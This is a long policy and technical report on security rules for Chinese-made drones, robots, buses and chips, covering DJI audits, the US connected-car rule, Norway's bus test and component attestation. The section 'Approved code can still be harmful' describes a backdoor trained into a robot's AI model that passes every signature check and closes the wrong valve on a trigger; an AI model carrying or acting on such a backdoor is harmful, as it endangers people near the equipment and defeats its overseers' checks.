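According to DroneXL, cleared drones can still contain Chinese motors, batteries and electronic speed controllers, because the original rules didn't name those parts. A speed controller runs firmware and does the same job in a drone as a motor controller does in a robot. The FCC therefore exempts some drones in which Chinese code may be the last to process a command before the propellers respond.

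A drone can lose its place on the list without failing a security test. In one week in March 2025, a periodic refresh removed eight companies and added three. The model a police department usually buys could therefore stop qualifying for the federal grants the department depends on.

### What the DJI audits found

DJI's drones have had more external testing than any robot. None of the main published audits found a backdoor or data going secretly to China.

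| Year | Auditor | Who commissioned it | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Kivu | DJI's law firm | Users control which data the drones store and send |
| 2019 | Interior Department, Idaho National Laboratory | US government | No data leaks found, in tests that included a locked-down government edition |
| 2020 | Booz Allen Hamilton | PrecisionHawk, an American drone company | No connections to China found, but several security weaknesses |
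| 2020, 2024 | FTI Consulting | DJI | Data sent to DJI's own servers stayed in the US |
| 2026 | OnDefend | DJI | No backdoor found, ten low-risk flaws |

The newest audit, OnDefend's *DJI Security Assessment* (2026), was also one of the more thorough. Testers spent almost five months on two models, recording network traffic, taking the drones apart and scanning for hidden radio signals. They bought the consumer drones without telling DJI and took the professional ones from dealers' stock, which made it harder for DJI to supply specially prepared units. They found nothing more serious than the ten low-risk flaws, one of which was that the controllers still made some internet connections in a mode meant to keep user data offline.

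sUAS News' *Inside the DJI Trust Center* (2026), a critical review of the audits, argues that DJI advertises them as proving much more than they do. FTI's conclusion about data staying in the United States, for instance, covered only DJI's own servers and left out connections to other companies' servers in Germany and Ireland. Booz Allen's two most damaging findings disappeared from its list of vulnerabilities after a software update during the audit, and it never retested most of the others. Fixing flaws during a test is good practice, so this is weak grounds for suspicion. The review itself says the audits don't show that DJI steals data or has a backdoor.

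DJI's payments are a reason for some caution, but the audits would not have settled the matter even without them. The government worried mainly about what Beijing might order DJI to do later, which testing current firmware can't show. OnDefend acknowledges that its results can't measure future security and recommends a full test of every firmware version. Congress had also asked for a finding by a national security agency, so a private report had no legal effect, however good. DJI is now suing the FCC over the listing, which it says will cost it $1.56 billion this year.

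The Interior Department tried a compromise. After a contractor found a data leak, the department and DJI developed a government edition with no Wi-Fi and no wireless updates. The department approved two models, only for data it could release to the public, and required a new evaluation before any update. The department later wrote in a fact sheet that the Pentagon had never given it a written report, classified or otherwise, of data breaches from its drones. This arrangement is probably the best precedent for confining a Chinese robot, but the department's leaders grounded the fleet anyway.

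### Prices, fleets and American manufacturers

The grounding lasted from late 2019 to October 2022, with exceptions for emergencies such as wildfires. It covered 810 drones, including 24 made in the United States with Chinese electronics, according to Defense Daily's *$1 Billion Market for North American Drones Opens Due to Government Restrictions*.

The replacement drones were expensive. *Federal Lands* (2024), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO, found that the department paid an average of about $2,600 per drone from 2017 to 2020 and more than $15,000 in 2023, after adjusting for inflation. The comparison is imperfect because the department's four most active bureaus bought only 23 drones in 2022 and 2023 combined, and the new models may not have been equivalent to the old ones. Officials also reported that approved drones arrived late, couldn't carry some specialized sensors and,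 in early tests, sometimes crashed.

The shortage affected firefighting even though firefighting was exempt from the rules. Bureaus couldn't replace their aging drones, and officials told GAO that using helicopters instead could cost more and put crews at greater risk. The National Park Service ordered fire-management drones in March 2024 and expected them in October, probably too late for that year's fire season.

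States had similar problems after federal restrictions tightened in late 2025. Transportation and aviation agencies in 25 states reported 467 affected drones in the Oregon Department of Aviation's survey, *Impacts of Federal Restrictions on State UAS Programs* (2026). Oregon grounded 21 of its 22 active drones, while Texas reported no effect because it had already bought compliant ones. The survey's estimate of the national cost to state agencies is very rough, ranging from $15 million to $210 million.

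Effects on police and farms are harder to measure. In 2023, Florida barred public agencies, including police, from using Chinese drones and set aside $25 million for replacements. Farmers can still use the crop-spraying drones they own, but the FCC's July proposal could stop further sales of foreign ones.

American manufacturers have gained customers and investment. The FCC says more than $4 billion has gone to US drone companies and related producers since the December 2025 listing. That figure doesn't separate the effect of the listing from that of the military's growing demand for drones, and the investment hasn't yet produced a supply of cheap drones. Skydio, the best-known American maker, stopped selling to consumers in 2023 and concentrated on businesses and governments.

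### China's sanctions on Skydio

In October 2024 China sanctioned Skydio over American arms sales to Taiwan. Skydio built its drones in the United States, but its only battery supplier was in China. Chinese officials told its suppliers to stop working with it, and Skydio rationed batteries to one per drone. It didn't expect batteries from new suppliers until the following spring.

The Pentagon had cleared Skydio's X10D drone that same year. Nothing suggests that it misjudged the drone's security, because a battery can be free of hidden functions and still be impossible to replace. The battery supplier reportedly belonged to a Japanese company, TDK, but this helped little because the factory was in China and had to obey Chinese orders.

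This is the strongest evidence from drones for the dependence part of the exclusion argument. It also shows that a ban on finished Chinese products may leave a domestic manufacturer as exposed as before. A robot maker in Ohio would need a second source for batteries and motors as well as an American assembly line. Rules based on each part's share of the cost don't identify which cheap parts could stop production if they became unavailable.

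### The connected-car rule

The Commerce Department issued a narrower rule for cars in January 2025. It covers passenger vehicles with a link to China or Russia and treats software and hardware separately.

From model year 2027, companies can't import or sell cars with Chinese or Russian software for automated driving or for communicating with the outside world. The ban on Chinese or Russian communications hardware, such as cellular and Wi-Fi modules, starts with model year 2030, or on January 1, 2029, for parts without a model year. Commerce set a later date for hardware because carmakers need longer to redesign parts and find new suppliers.

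A link exists if the supplier is owned by, controlled by, or subject to the jurisdiction or direction of either country. German and Japanese parts are therefore allowed unless their supplier is under Chinese control. Starting with model year 2027, the rule also bars carmakers with such a link from selling connected cars in the US, even if they build them there. Polestar, a Swedish brand under Chinese control that builds cars in South Carolina, warned in 2024 that the proposed rule would effectively shut it out of the US market. The robot listing has no such ownership test.

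Carmakers and hardware importers must file declarations of conformity, which state that they have checked their supply chains and comply with the rule. Commerce proposed requiring full lists of hardware and software parts, but dropped the requirement after industry objected. A company that can't comply may apply for a specific authorization, which Commerce can grant with conditions that reduce the risk.

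If the same rule applied to the pump-station robot, it would cover the Chinese radio and any steering software written by a Chinese company. It would not cover the Chinese lidar, because for automated driving the rule covers only software, not sensors. It would not cover the motor controllers either. The rule's definition of software excludes firmware. The rule also generally exempts open-source software, so it might not cover openly published weights.

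It's too early to judge the results. Model year 2027 cars have only recently gone on sale, and the hardware ban is still years away. Declarations depend on carmakers knowing their suppliers' suppliers, and the drone cases show that some companies may lie.

### The Norwegian bus test

Ruter, the public transport operator for Oslo and the surrounding region, tested how much control a foreign manufacturer had over its buses. In 2025 it drove two electric buses into a mine, where outside signals couldn't reach them. One was a new bus from the Chinese company Yutong, and the other was a three-year-old VDL from the Netherlands.

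Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* reports that Yutong could reach its bus through a mobile connection to install updates and run diagnostics. The connection gave access to the control system for the battery and power supply, so Yutong could in theory stop the bus. The VDL bus in the test couldn't receive updates this way. The cameras on the buses weren't connected to the internet.

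Yutong called remote control "technically impossible", according to Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations*. The test didn't show Yutong stopping a bus, and Ruter didn't accuse the company of planning to. The comparison was also an unfair test of national origin. The Norwegian bus industry argued on transport.no (2025) that a new European bus would have had many of the same components and a similar connection.

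The test was more useful for finding a remedy. The Yutong bus had only one route between its critical systems and the outside world, so Ruter could easily isolate the bus. Ruter said it was developing firewalls and a way to delay incoming updates so its staff could inspect them first. It warned that later buses, with more automation and more closely connected systems, would be harder to secure.

Norway's transport ministry has since concluded that these weaknesses can affect any modern bus. Its *Forslag til endring i forskrift om utslippskrav til kjøretøy ved offentlig anskaffelse* (2026) cites an assessment by Norway's domestic security service that Chinese actors are unlikely to attack Chinese vehicle brands directly. The ministry worries more about depending on a few suppliers, because a cyberattack on one of them, or a trade dispute, could disable much of the fleet. Countries without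 a security partnership with Norway supplied 65% of its new buses in 2025, up from almost none in 2018, according to magyarbusz.info's *Norway moves to curb the rise of Chinese buses* (2026).

The ministry proposes that a substantial share of each region's buses come from partner countries, and has asked whether to set a firm limit on the rest. If suitable electric buses aren't available, a region could buy another kind, possibly even diesel. The proposal would keep some buses running if China cut off support, without scrapping the Chinese ones.

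### What a robot rule could borrow

The most useful idea in the car rule is to regulate software separately from hardware, with its own deadline. The current robot test ignores software. A robot rule would have to go further than the car rule and cover firmware, update servers and model weights. The car rule has no track record yet, so the argument for this approach depends on how robots work.

The Pentagon's reusable clearance for parts also suits robots, because many models use the same computers, lidars and radios. Titan's ten days show that clearance can be quick, but they are not evidence that it can find a backdoor. The list of parts to examine should include motor controllers from the start, and a clearance should lapse if the firmware changes without review.

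Ruter's delay on updates is the most practical measure for the water utility, and it has had some physical testing. It would work best on a robot whose only outside connection passes through one gateway. A robot with several radios and a closed computer controlling its walking would be harder to isolate. The utility would still need someone who could inspect the updates.

A robot rule could also exempt some robots based on their capabilities, as the toy drone rule does. A small robot with no camera, no network connection and too little strength to hurt anyone poses little risk, wherever it comes from. But nobody has measured whether such exemptions let harmful products through.

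A limit on dependence makes sense for a city with 500 buses, but a utility with one robot can't diversify its fleet. The utility could instead require a stock of spare batteries and legs, or a plan for sending a person to close the valves. Skydio's experience is good evidence for requiring spares, because a second battery supplier would have protected its customers better than another security audit.

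The evidence is strongest on timing. The Interior Department restricted its drones before it could buy adequate replacements, and its fleet shrank for years. Since China builds most humanoid robots, an immediate ban on all Chinese parts would probably cause a similar shortage. Setting earlier deadlines for software and radios than for motors and batteries would address the risk of remote control first and give manufacturers time to find other suppliers.

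## What component attestation can prove about a robot

Any rule about a robot's parts depends on knowing which parts are in it and what code they run. A bill of materials is the manufacturer's own list of those parts. Attestation adds signed evidence, supplied by the parts themselves, of the code they are running. This evidence can show that a robot runs an approved version of the code, but not that the version is harmless.

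### Bills of materials

A hardware bill of materials lists a product's chips, boards and other parts, with their suppliers. A software bill of materials lists its programs and the libraries they use, with version numbers, so a buyer can look up known flaws. With an accurate software bill of materials, a phone company could have spotted the many copies of OpenSSL in Huawei's base-station software without reading any code.

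An AI bill of materials lists models and training data. For the pump-station robot, it would name the published model, its version, the laboratory that trained it and the recordings that the local software firm used to adapt it. CycloneDX and SPDX, two common formats for software bills of materials, also have entries for models and datasets.

In July 2026 the FCC proposed requiring signed hardware and software lists from companies that apply to have a device certified. The lists would have to include:

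- the device's producer and place of production
- the producer and place of production of every component, including software and firmware
- the percentage of component value that comes from each place

A company would have 30 days to report any change to the lists.

The FCC estimates that a hardware list could cost up to $10,000 per product, and that a software list for an existing program would cost less than $5,000. It expects lists for new software to cost almost nothing, because free tools can generate them. It also thinks about half of the equipment it reviews already meets the proposed requirements.

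*The FCC Looks Inside the Box* (Petro and Richards, 2026) gives the software figure as a cost per device, but the FCC's text applies it to each program. If each of the six code-running components in the Ohio-built robot had one existing program, the lists for that model could cost up to $40,000. A company selling thousands of robots would hardly notice this cost, but for a startup selling ten it could be as much as $4,000 per robot.

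CCIA (2026), a computer and communications trade group lobbying for narrower rules, estimates that the FCC's 2026 Covered List actions could cost businesses $5.3 billion over five years, or about $7.7 billion if the FCC also adopts its proposed rules. The extra $2.4 billion covers more than bills of materials.

The FCC hasn't adopted the proposal. Replies to comments were due September 21, according to *FCC Changes Equipment Authorization Rules* (2026), a summary by the law firm Lerman Senter that compares the lists to an "ingredient label". *Wireless Roundup (December 2026)* gives the agenda for the FCC's December 17 meeting, which doesn't include the proposal. The FCC also asked whether to require lists only for product categories on the Covered List, or only for important parts such as chips. Robots joined the Covered List five days after the FCC released the proposal, so the requirement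 could apply to them even if the FCC limits it to listed categories.

A company can easily write a false list. The FCC caught Odyssey Robot's allegedly false claim of American production only because the company had volunteered the name of an assembler, which denied doing the work. Mandatory lists would give officials more names to check. But the proposal wouldn't require companies to say who can update each part, although the application for Conditional Approval does. The proposal also doesn't mention AI models. The robot listing treats model weights as software, so the FCC might decide the software list must include them.

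### The root of trust and measured boot

A list cannot show what a particular robot is currently running. To find out, the utility needs evidence from the robot's own computers, but an altered program could report that it was the original.

Attestation gets around this with hashes. A hash is a short number computed from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single bit gives a completely different one. With a modern hash function, nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash.

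The standard description of the process is Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, also known as RFC 9334. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops the internet's technical standards, published it. One of its examples is a computer that starts in stages. On the pump-station robot's main computer, this would work as follows:

1. When the power comes on, permanent code in the chip computes the hash of the bootloader, a small program that loads the operating system. It records the hash and starts the bootloader.
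2. The bootloader computes and records the hash of the operating system's core, then starts it.
3. The operating system can do the same for applications, including the one that runs the AI model.

Measured boot records each program's hash before the program runs, so an altered program can't hide its own alteration. A separate security chip, often a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), can protect the record. The chip combines each new hash with the value it already holds and hashes the result, so later software can add to the record but can't erase anything from it.

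Measured boot records whatever code starts, even if it's malicious. Secure boot blocks code that lacks a valid signature. A robot can use both.

Nothing computes the hash of the permanent code that starts the chain in step 1, so the utility has to trust what the manufacturer says about that code. Birkholz and colleagues call such a component a root of trust. They point out that a TPM depends on another component to supply the hashes. If the permanent code supplies false hashes, the TPM will sign them.

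Anyone who has a copy of the signing key can forge evidence. Some factories generate keys on their own equipment and copy them into the devices, so the factory could keep copies. Birkholz and colleagues consider it safer for the device to generate its own key and never release the secret half. The factory then only has to make sure it registers the right public half.

### The roles in attestation

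Birkholz and colleagues divide attestation into several roles. The robot is the *attester*, which supplies evidence. A *verifier* checks the evidence, and a *relying party* uses the result to make a decision. Manufacturers usually have two roles. They endorse the device by vouching for its key and its root of trust, and they supply *reference values*, the hashes that approved software should produce.

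At the pumping station, the verifier could be a server in the utility's own building, and the relying party could be the gateway that controls access to the network. A check would have four steps:

1. The verifier sends the robot a random number.
2. The robot signs its recorded hashes together with that number and sends them back.
3. The verifier confirms that the signature comes from a key the manufacturer endorsed, then compares the hashes with the reference values.
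4. The gateway lets the robot onto the network if the result meets the utility's policy.

The random number stops anyone from replaying evidence from an earlier check. It doesn't show when the robot computed the hashes, which may have been at start-up several weeks before.

*Concise Reference Integrity Manifest* (Birkholz, Fossati and colleagues, 2024), a draft standard for exchanging reference values, lists distributors and device owners as possible sources of them, along with manufacturers. So a reviewer who had read the firmware's source code and rebuilt it could presumably supply the hash of that build, and the utility could check that its own robot runs the same firmware. This would fix one of the main problems at Britain's Huawei centre, whose inspectors couldn't show that the code they had read was the code in British networks.

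RFC 9334 describes a use case in which equipment that could cause harm can require attestation before it accepts a command. At a water utility, a pump controller could ignore commands from a robot whose software had changed. This works only for electronic commands, so it wouldn't stop the robot from closing a valve by turning the handle with its arm.

A supplier can also use attestation against the owner. In another of the document's examples, a manufacturer hides the details of its AI model from customers by encrypting the model and releasing the key only after the device proves that it has a protected environment. A utility that bought such a robot would know that the right model was running but couldn't have anyone inspect the weights.

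### How parts identify themselves to the main computer

A robot contains many small computers, and the verifier usually can't communicate with them directly. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of a large network router with several removable modules, one of which collects signed evidence from the others, adds its own and sends everything to the verifier. A robot's main computer could do the same.

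The main computer needs a common protocol for checking parts from different makers. The best-known one is the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), from the industry association DMTF. According to slides from the Linux Plumbers Conference (2022), the computer first challenges a component to prove its identity, then requests its measurements. The component responds to the challenge by signing it with a secret key, and a certificate links that key to the component's maker. The measurements are typically hashes of the component's firmware. The component can also check the computer's identity.

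DMTF's *SPDM Specification* also covers encrypted connections, which prevent anyone from altering messages between two parts of the robot. Engineers from Alibaba and Lenovo, as well as Intel, NVIDIA and Google, contributed to the current version, from May 2025. SPDM became an international standard in February 2026, as ISO/IEC's *Security protocol and data model (SPDM) collection* (2026).

The technology comes from data centers. The uses listed at the 2022 conference were in servers and storage drives, and NVIDIA (2025) documents SPDM certificates for its network hardware. A lidar or motor controller could use SPDM in principle, but a buyer shouldn't assume that it does.

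A small part may have no room for TPM. Trusted Computing Group's *Hardware Requirements for a Device Identifier Composition Engine* describes a cheaper alternative, usually called DICE. The chip needs a unique secret and a tiny built-in engine that is the only thing able to read it. Mihalcea, in a presentation on the method, describes what happens when the chip starts:

1. The engine computes the hash of the first program, along with the chip's hardware state and configuration.
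2. It combines this measurement with the secret to produce a new value.
3. It locks the secret away, erases it from memory and starts the first program.
4. That program measures the next one and repeats the calculation, using the new value in place of the original secret.

In symbols, where *f* is a function that nobody can practically run backward:

value₁ = *f*(secret, measurement of program 1)

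value₂ = *f*(value₁, measurement of program 2)

Each program derives its keys from its own value. If someone alters program 1, value₁ and value₂ change, and so do the keys derived from them. The chip then can't produce the signature that the verifier expects. Altered firmware on a part with DICE can't easily pass as the original, because it would need keys that only the original firmware can obtain.

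The engine itself is an exception. A maker can design it to accept updates, but the calculation doesn't include those updates, and the specification requires the buyer to trust them. The standards are also still changing. The Trusted Computing Group's *DICE Attestation Architecture* (2026) was a release candidate in July. OpenPRoT, an openly published root-of-trust design, combines DICE and SPDM with the roles in RFC 9334, so the three are at least meant to work together.

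### Signing a model file

Model weights are stored in files, so a publisher can sign them as a robot maker signs firmware. The publisher computes the hash of each file in the model, puts the hashes in a list and signs the list with a secret key. Anyone who downloads the model can recompute the hashes and check the signature with the publisher's public key. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, has published a format for these signatures.

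A robot's computer could hash a model with seven billion weights, like OpenVLA, in about 14 seconds. This assumes two bytes per weight, which makes the file about 14 gigabytes, and a hashing speed of one gigabyte per second.

The laboratory's signature stops matching as soon as the local software firm retrains the model, because changing any weight changes the hash. The firm then has to sign the new file itself. Its signature proves that the file came from the firm, but not which model the firm started from or what data it used for training. An AI bill of materials can record that history, but the utility would again be relying on the firm's honesty.

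A valid signature on a stored file doesn't prove that the robot is using that file. The main computer has to hash the weights as it loads them and include the result in its evidence.

### The pump-station robot at start-up

The table shows what the utility could learn when the robot starts up for its night round if all the suppliers cooperate and every part with a reasonably capable processor has its own key. This is a best case based on the published standards, and no company appears to have publicly documented a commercial robot that does all of it.

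| Part | Claim | Who signs it | What a passed check rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main computer | Hashes of its boot code and operating system | The computer, with a key its US designer endorses | Changes to this software since approval | Flaws or hidden functions in the approved software |
| Walking computer | Hashes of its firmware | The computer, with a key the Chinese robot maker endorses | Firmware that an outsider altered | Hidden functions, and forged evidence if the maker can use the key |
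| Radio | Its identity and firmware hash | The radio, with a key its chip supplier endorses | A substitute radio or unapproved firmware | Hidden functions in the approved firmware |
| Lidar | Its identity and firmware hash | The lidar, with a key the robot maker endorses | A substitute lidar or unapproved firmware | Whether the distances it measures are true |
| Motor controllers | Firmware version numbers | The walking computer, on their behalf | An accidental mismatch between versions | Altered firmware that reports the expected version |
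| Model weights | Hash of the model file | The software firm signs the file, and the main computer signs the hash of what it loaded | A substitute or damaged file | A backdoor that was there before the firm signed |
| Maker's cloud service | None | Nobody | Nothing | Any change on the maker's servers |

The main computer gathers all this evidence and forwards it to the utility's verifier. A hacker who controlled the main computer couldn't use it to forge the lidar's signature, but could leave out the lidar's evidence. The verifier therefore needs a list of the parts that should send evidence, which an accurate hardware bill of materials provides.

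The closed walking computer is a bigger problem. The motor controllers and the radio connect to it, so their evidence has to pass through a computer that the utility can't inspect. The radio signs its evidence, which protects it on the way, but the motor controllers don't sign theirs.

### Approved code can still be harmful

If a laboratory trained a backdoor into the model before releasing it, the software firm might retrain the model, fail to notice the backdoor and sign the result. The robot would then load the signed file and pass every hash and signature check, but still close the wrong valve when the trigger appeared. Better cryptography wouldn't help, because the check compares the loaded file with the approved one, which contains the backdoor.

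Attestation would also have missed the best-documented backdoor in a commercial robot. Unitree itself installed the remote-access service on the Go1, so it was part of the robot's expected software and a check against Unitree's reference values would have passed. Later Unitree robots with a Bluetooth flaw would have passed too, since the firmware that contained the flaw was genuine. The DJI Romo vacuum's flaw was on DJI's servers, so no evidence from the vacuum could have revealed it.

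Attestation is much more useful for detecting changes. Suppose a government orders the robot maker to send altered firmware only to the utility. If the utility accepts only hashes that a reviewer approved, the altered version won't match, even though the maker signed it. But the evidence comes from the computer that controls walking, which the maker designed and may be able to make report the old hash. The check therefore protects the American computer from the Chinese maker better than it protects the maker's own computer. Anyone who endorses a key has similar power over the evidence, whatever country they are in.

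Birkholz and colleagues distinguish trustworthiness, which is a quality of a system, from trust, which is a choice someone makes about it. Attestation supplies information for that choice, and the utility can still reasonably confine a robot that has passed every check.

### Parts that cannot hold keys

DICE needs a small amount of hardware support. According to Linaro, which develops software for Arm processors, the chip's secret must be unique, only the DICE engine should be able to read it, and nothing should be able to rewrite it. A cheap motor controller may have no memory that meets those conditions. If ordinary firmware can read the secret, altered firmware can read it too and use it to sign anything.

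Birkholz and colleagues note that in the simplest products, such as wireless speakers, a strong case may be the only thing protecting the signing key. They allow a device that can't sign anything to send its evidence over a protected connection, but the receiver then has to vouch for it, which they warn always creates significant risk. In the robot, the computer that controls walking would vouch for a dozen or so motor controllers, so the utility would have to trust a Chinese-made computer's report about Chinese-made parts.

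So the evidence is weakest for some of the parts that matter most to people nearby. An independent safety controller helps more here because it doesn't depend on what the motor controllers report.

### Updates and changes after start-up

Every update changes a hash, so a robot that installs new walking firmware will fail its check if the verifier's reference values predate the release, even if nobody has tampered with the robot. The SPDM specification lets a part send notices before an update and after its measurements change. These should make such failures easier to explain, but someone still has to decide whether to accept the new version.

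The utility could save effort by accepting any firmware that carries the maker's signature. This would keep out criminals who don't have the maker's key, but not an altered update signed with that key and sent to one customer. Accepting only reviewed hashes would protect against both, but it would require the estimated 24 reviews a year for the Ohio-built robot and delay security fixes. The utility also has to remove old hashes from its list, or someone could reinstall an outdated version with a known flaw and still pass attestation.

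Between updates, an attacker may take over a running program without changing its file on disk or the hash recorded at start-up. Birkholz and colleagues acknowledge that a device's state can always change just after it produces its evidence, and that frequent checks can only shorten the gap. If a robot runs for weeks without restarting, even hourly checks may return the same old hashes unless the robot measures its software again.

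### Models that run in the cloud

Some robots send camera images to a server and receive movements or plans in return. Such a robot can attest only to the program that contacts the server. The company that runs the server could replace the model between one task and the next without changing any of the robot's hashes.

A server can also be an attester if it has suitable protected hardware. The evidence would have to cover the model as well as the server's software, and the company might move the work to another machine at any time. The utility would also need the company's agreement. Downloading signed weights is much simpler for a buyer that wants to know which model controls its robot.

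### Authentic readings that are false

A signature on a sensor reading shows which device sent it and that nobody altered it on the way, but not that the reading is true. If someone dazzles a lidar with another laser, a lidar running approved firmware will still measure the wrong distances and sign them with a genuine key.

*Seeing is Not Believing* (Shen, Geng and colleagues, 2026) showed that readings from a real robot arm could be false even when authenticated by the security features of ROS 2, a widely used set of robot software. For the utility, a robot's signed report that a valve is closed is therefore weaker evidence than a separate pressure gauge on the pipe. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management* (2026) similarly warns that drone flight controllers may take unsafe actions if they receive invalid sensor data.

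### Attestation built for robots and drones

Researchers have designed attestation for robots and drones, but the few published tests don't show how much overhead it would add to a working robot. *Credential Masquerading and OpenSSL Spy* (2019) still called TPMs in robots "a novel thought". It recommended them for computers running ROS 2 and described a system that checks a computer's start-up measurements before admitting it to the network.

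The most complete design is probably PD-ROS, in *Privadome* (2022), a project to protect people's privacy from delivery drones. PD-ROS uses a protected area of an Arm processor as its root of trust. That area measures the drone's ordinary software at start-up, and the system then measures each application as it launches. *Privadome* acknowledges that an attacker could still compromise a program after it has been measured. It suggests also recording the path a program takes through its code, which might expose such an attack. PD-ROS also restricts which programs can exchange messages, reportedly with no runtime overhead, but that figure doesn't include attestation.

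Other published overheads are for related techniques:

- *Runtime Verification and Field-based Testing for ROS-based Robotic Systems* (2024) cites a test in which authenticating and encrypting ROS messages added 2% to 5% to the average processor load. This protects messages and doesn't identify the code that sent them.
- *Enforcing MAVLink Safety & Security Properties Via Refined Multiparty Session Types* (2025) tested "dynamic attestation" on ArduPilot and PX4, two autopilot programs for drones. Despite the name, it checks whether messages follow set rules. In a simulated mission with 100 waypoints, the added memory use and delay were small in absolute terms but looked high in proportion.

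The drone test probably overstates the relative increase in delay. Both programs ran on one computer, where a message took less than 0.03 milliseconds to arrive. A real link between a drone and its ground station typically takes 2 to 5 milliseconds, so the same added delay would be a much smaller share of the total.

Large fleets need a way to check many machines at once. *A Comprehensive Survey of Unmanned Aerial Systems' Risks and Mitigation Strategies* (2025) describes a protocol for drone swarms. Each drone compares its software with an approved configuration and shares the result, and the drones then agree on the state of the swarm. The survey reports that another protocol, SEDA, can handle up to a million devices. That number presumably comes from simulation, since nobody operates a drone swarm that large. The 2026 survey of drone traffic management still lists lightweight attestation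 for fleets as a topic for future research.

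## Who could vouch for components across rival jurisdictions

A buyer who relies on attestation still has to trust whoever signs the evidence and approves the code. The Ohio utility may doubt a Chinese laboratory's approval, and Chinese buyers and their government are just as suspicious of American chips.

### China's dispute with NVIDIA

On July 31, 2025, China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA over the H20, an AI chip designed for sale in China under US export limits. The regulator was worried that someone could track the chips and turn them off remotely (Fortune, 2025). It ordered NVIDIA to explain the risk of backdoors and submit supporting documents. A summons isn't normally a penalty under Chinese law (Geopolitechs, *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*).

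The same day, NVIDIA denied that its chips had backdoors. *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, a blog post by its chief security officer, also argued that nobody should build such controls into chips, because hackers would find and use them. It gave the example of the Clipper Chip, a 1993 US encryption chip with built-in government access, in which researchers found fundamental flaws.

The regulator doesn't appear to have published any technical evidence, so there is little reason to believe that the H20 had a backdoor. But NVIDIA's denial is only a manufacturer's promise, which supporters of exclusion wouldn't accept from Unitree. Inspectors could compare the chip with its design file, but NVIDIA would have to give that file to people Beijing trusts. That would expose trade secrets and probably require a US export license.

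The dispute apparently ended without a published finding. Within two weeks, Beijing was discouraging companies from using the H20, especially for government work, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). NVIDIA later stopped making the chip. The US then approved sales of the more powerful H200 to ten Chinese companies, but none had bought one by mid-May 2026.

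China probably had other reasons besides security. Brookings' *Ball game's over* (2026) argues that Beijing wants to develop its own chip industry and no longer considers American suppliers reliable. The US robot listing similarly combines a plausible security concern with an economic motive.

### Location checks in exported chips

The Chinese regulator had some grounds for asking about tracking. In May 2025, members of Congress had introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require checks on whether exported AI chips had been smuggled to China. The June 2026 text, in Huizenga (2026), *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, allows several methods:

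- inspections at the customer's site
- regular statements from a US-based company, or another entity the government considers reliable, that every chip is accounted for
- messages between the chip and a trusted server

The last method can work by timing the chip's reply. Light travels about 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so if a signal goes from the server to the chip and back within a millisecond, the chip can't be more than 150 kilometers away. A smuggled chip could delay its reply to seem farther away, but it couldn't seem closer than it is. The server also needs a signature to confirm that the right chip replied, so this method is a form of attestation and depends on the chip's key and firmware.

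Huizenga's text says it doesn't direct the government to require a kill switch or anything that would meaningfully weaken a chip's security. This may not reassure Beijing, because the text doesn't forbid kill switches either. The text also excludes chips that aren't designed or marketed for data centers, which seems to exempt a robot's onboard computer.

Supporters and chipmakers disagree about whether the checks are practical. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes NVIDIA, called them "potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says NVIDIA's representatives told him privately that the company could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). NVIDIA didn't confirm this. The government's own costs would be small. The Congressional Budget Office's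 *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates them at $12 million through 2031, enough for ten more employees.

The bill was close to passing in early December 2026. Congressional leaders had agreed to include it in the annual defense bill, and the last senator whose approval they needed approved it on December 3 (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). Beijing had denounced the plan in July as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

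On November 30, without waiting for the law, NVIDIA said that cloud companies outside the US that specialize in renting out AI chips would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software. IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) explains that the software verifies the chips' identity and location for US government audits. Customers know about the software, so it isn't a backdoor. However, NVIDIA's 2025 blog post defended monitoring software as optional and under the user's control, and these customers no longer have a choice. A Chinese official could reasonably ask what else Washington might require later, much as American officials ask about Beijing and Unitree.

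### What existing certificates cover

Common Criteria is the main international system for certifying product security. The maker lists the product's security claims, a licensed laboratory tests them, and a national agency issues the certificate. About 30 countries recognize each other's certificates, including the United States, Germany, Japan and India, but not China or Russia. They generally recognize certificates only up to the second of seven levels of scrutiny, and evaluators don't have to see source code until the fourth. A certificate also covers only the version of the product that was evaluated, not the next firmware update.

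A government may still distrust a supplier whose products are certified. European agencies have certified Huawei products under Common Criteria, but several European countries have restricted the company. The recognition agreement allows this, since members can refuse a certificate on national security grounds.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers almost anything with software that can connect to a network, including most robots. Since September 11, 2026, makers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting. From December 11, 2027, they must also:

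- sell products without known exploitable vulnerabilities
- provide security updates, normally for at least five years
- keep a software bill of materials
- secure any cloud service of theirs that the product needs in order to work

The last requirement is especially useful for robots, since it would probably cover a flaw like the one on DJI's servers. But robots don't appear on the act's lists of products that need stricter assessment, so most robot makers can certify their own products. The act defines software as computer code, so it is unclear whether model weights count. The act lets regulators consider "non-technical risk factors" when they judge how dangerous a product is, and these could include pressure from a foreign government.

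The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 20, 2027, mainly covers physical safety. A robot's connections must not create a hazard, its safety software must resist tampering, and the robot must be able to show which version of that software is installed. An outside body must assess some machines whose safety functions use machine learning. If the pump-station robot had a separate, conventional safety controller, its VLA model would probably not need that assessment.

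Consumer labels are easier to understand but often require fewer checks. Singapore's label has four levels. The lowest two rely on the maker's own declaration, and the highest requires a laboratory to try to break into the product. Singapore has mutual recognition agreements for these labels with Finland, Germany and South Korea.

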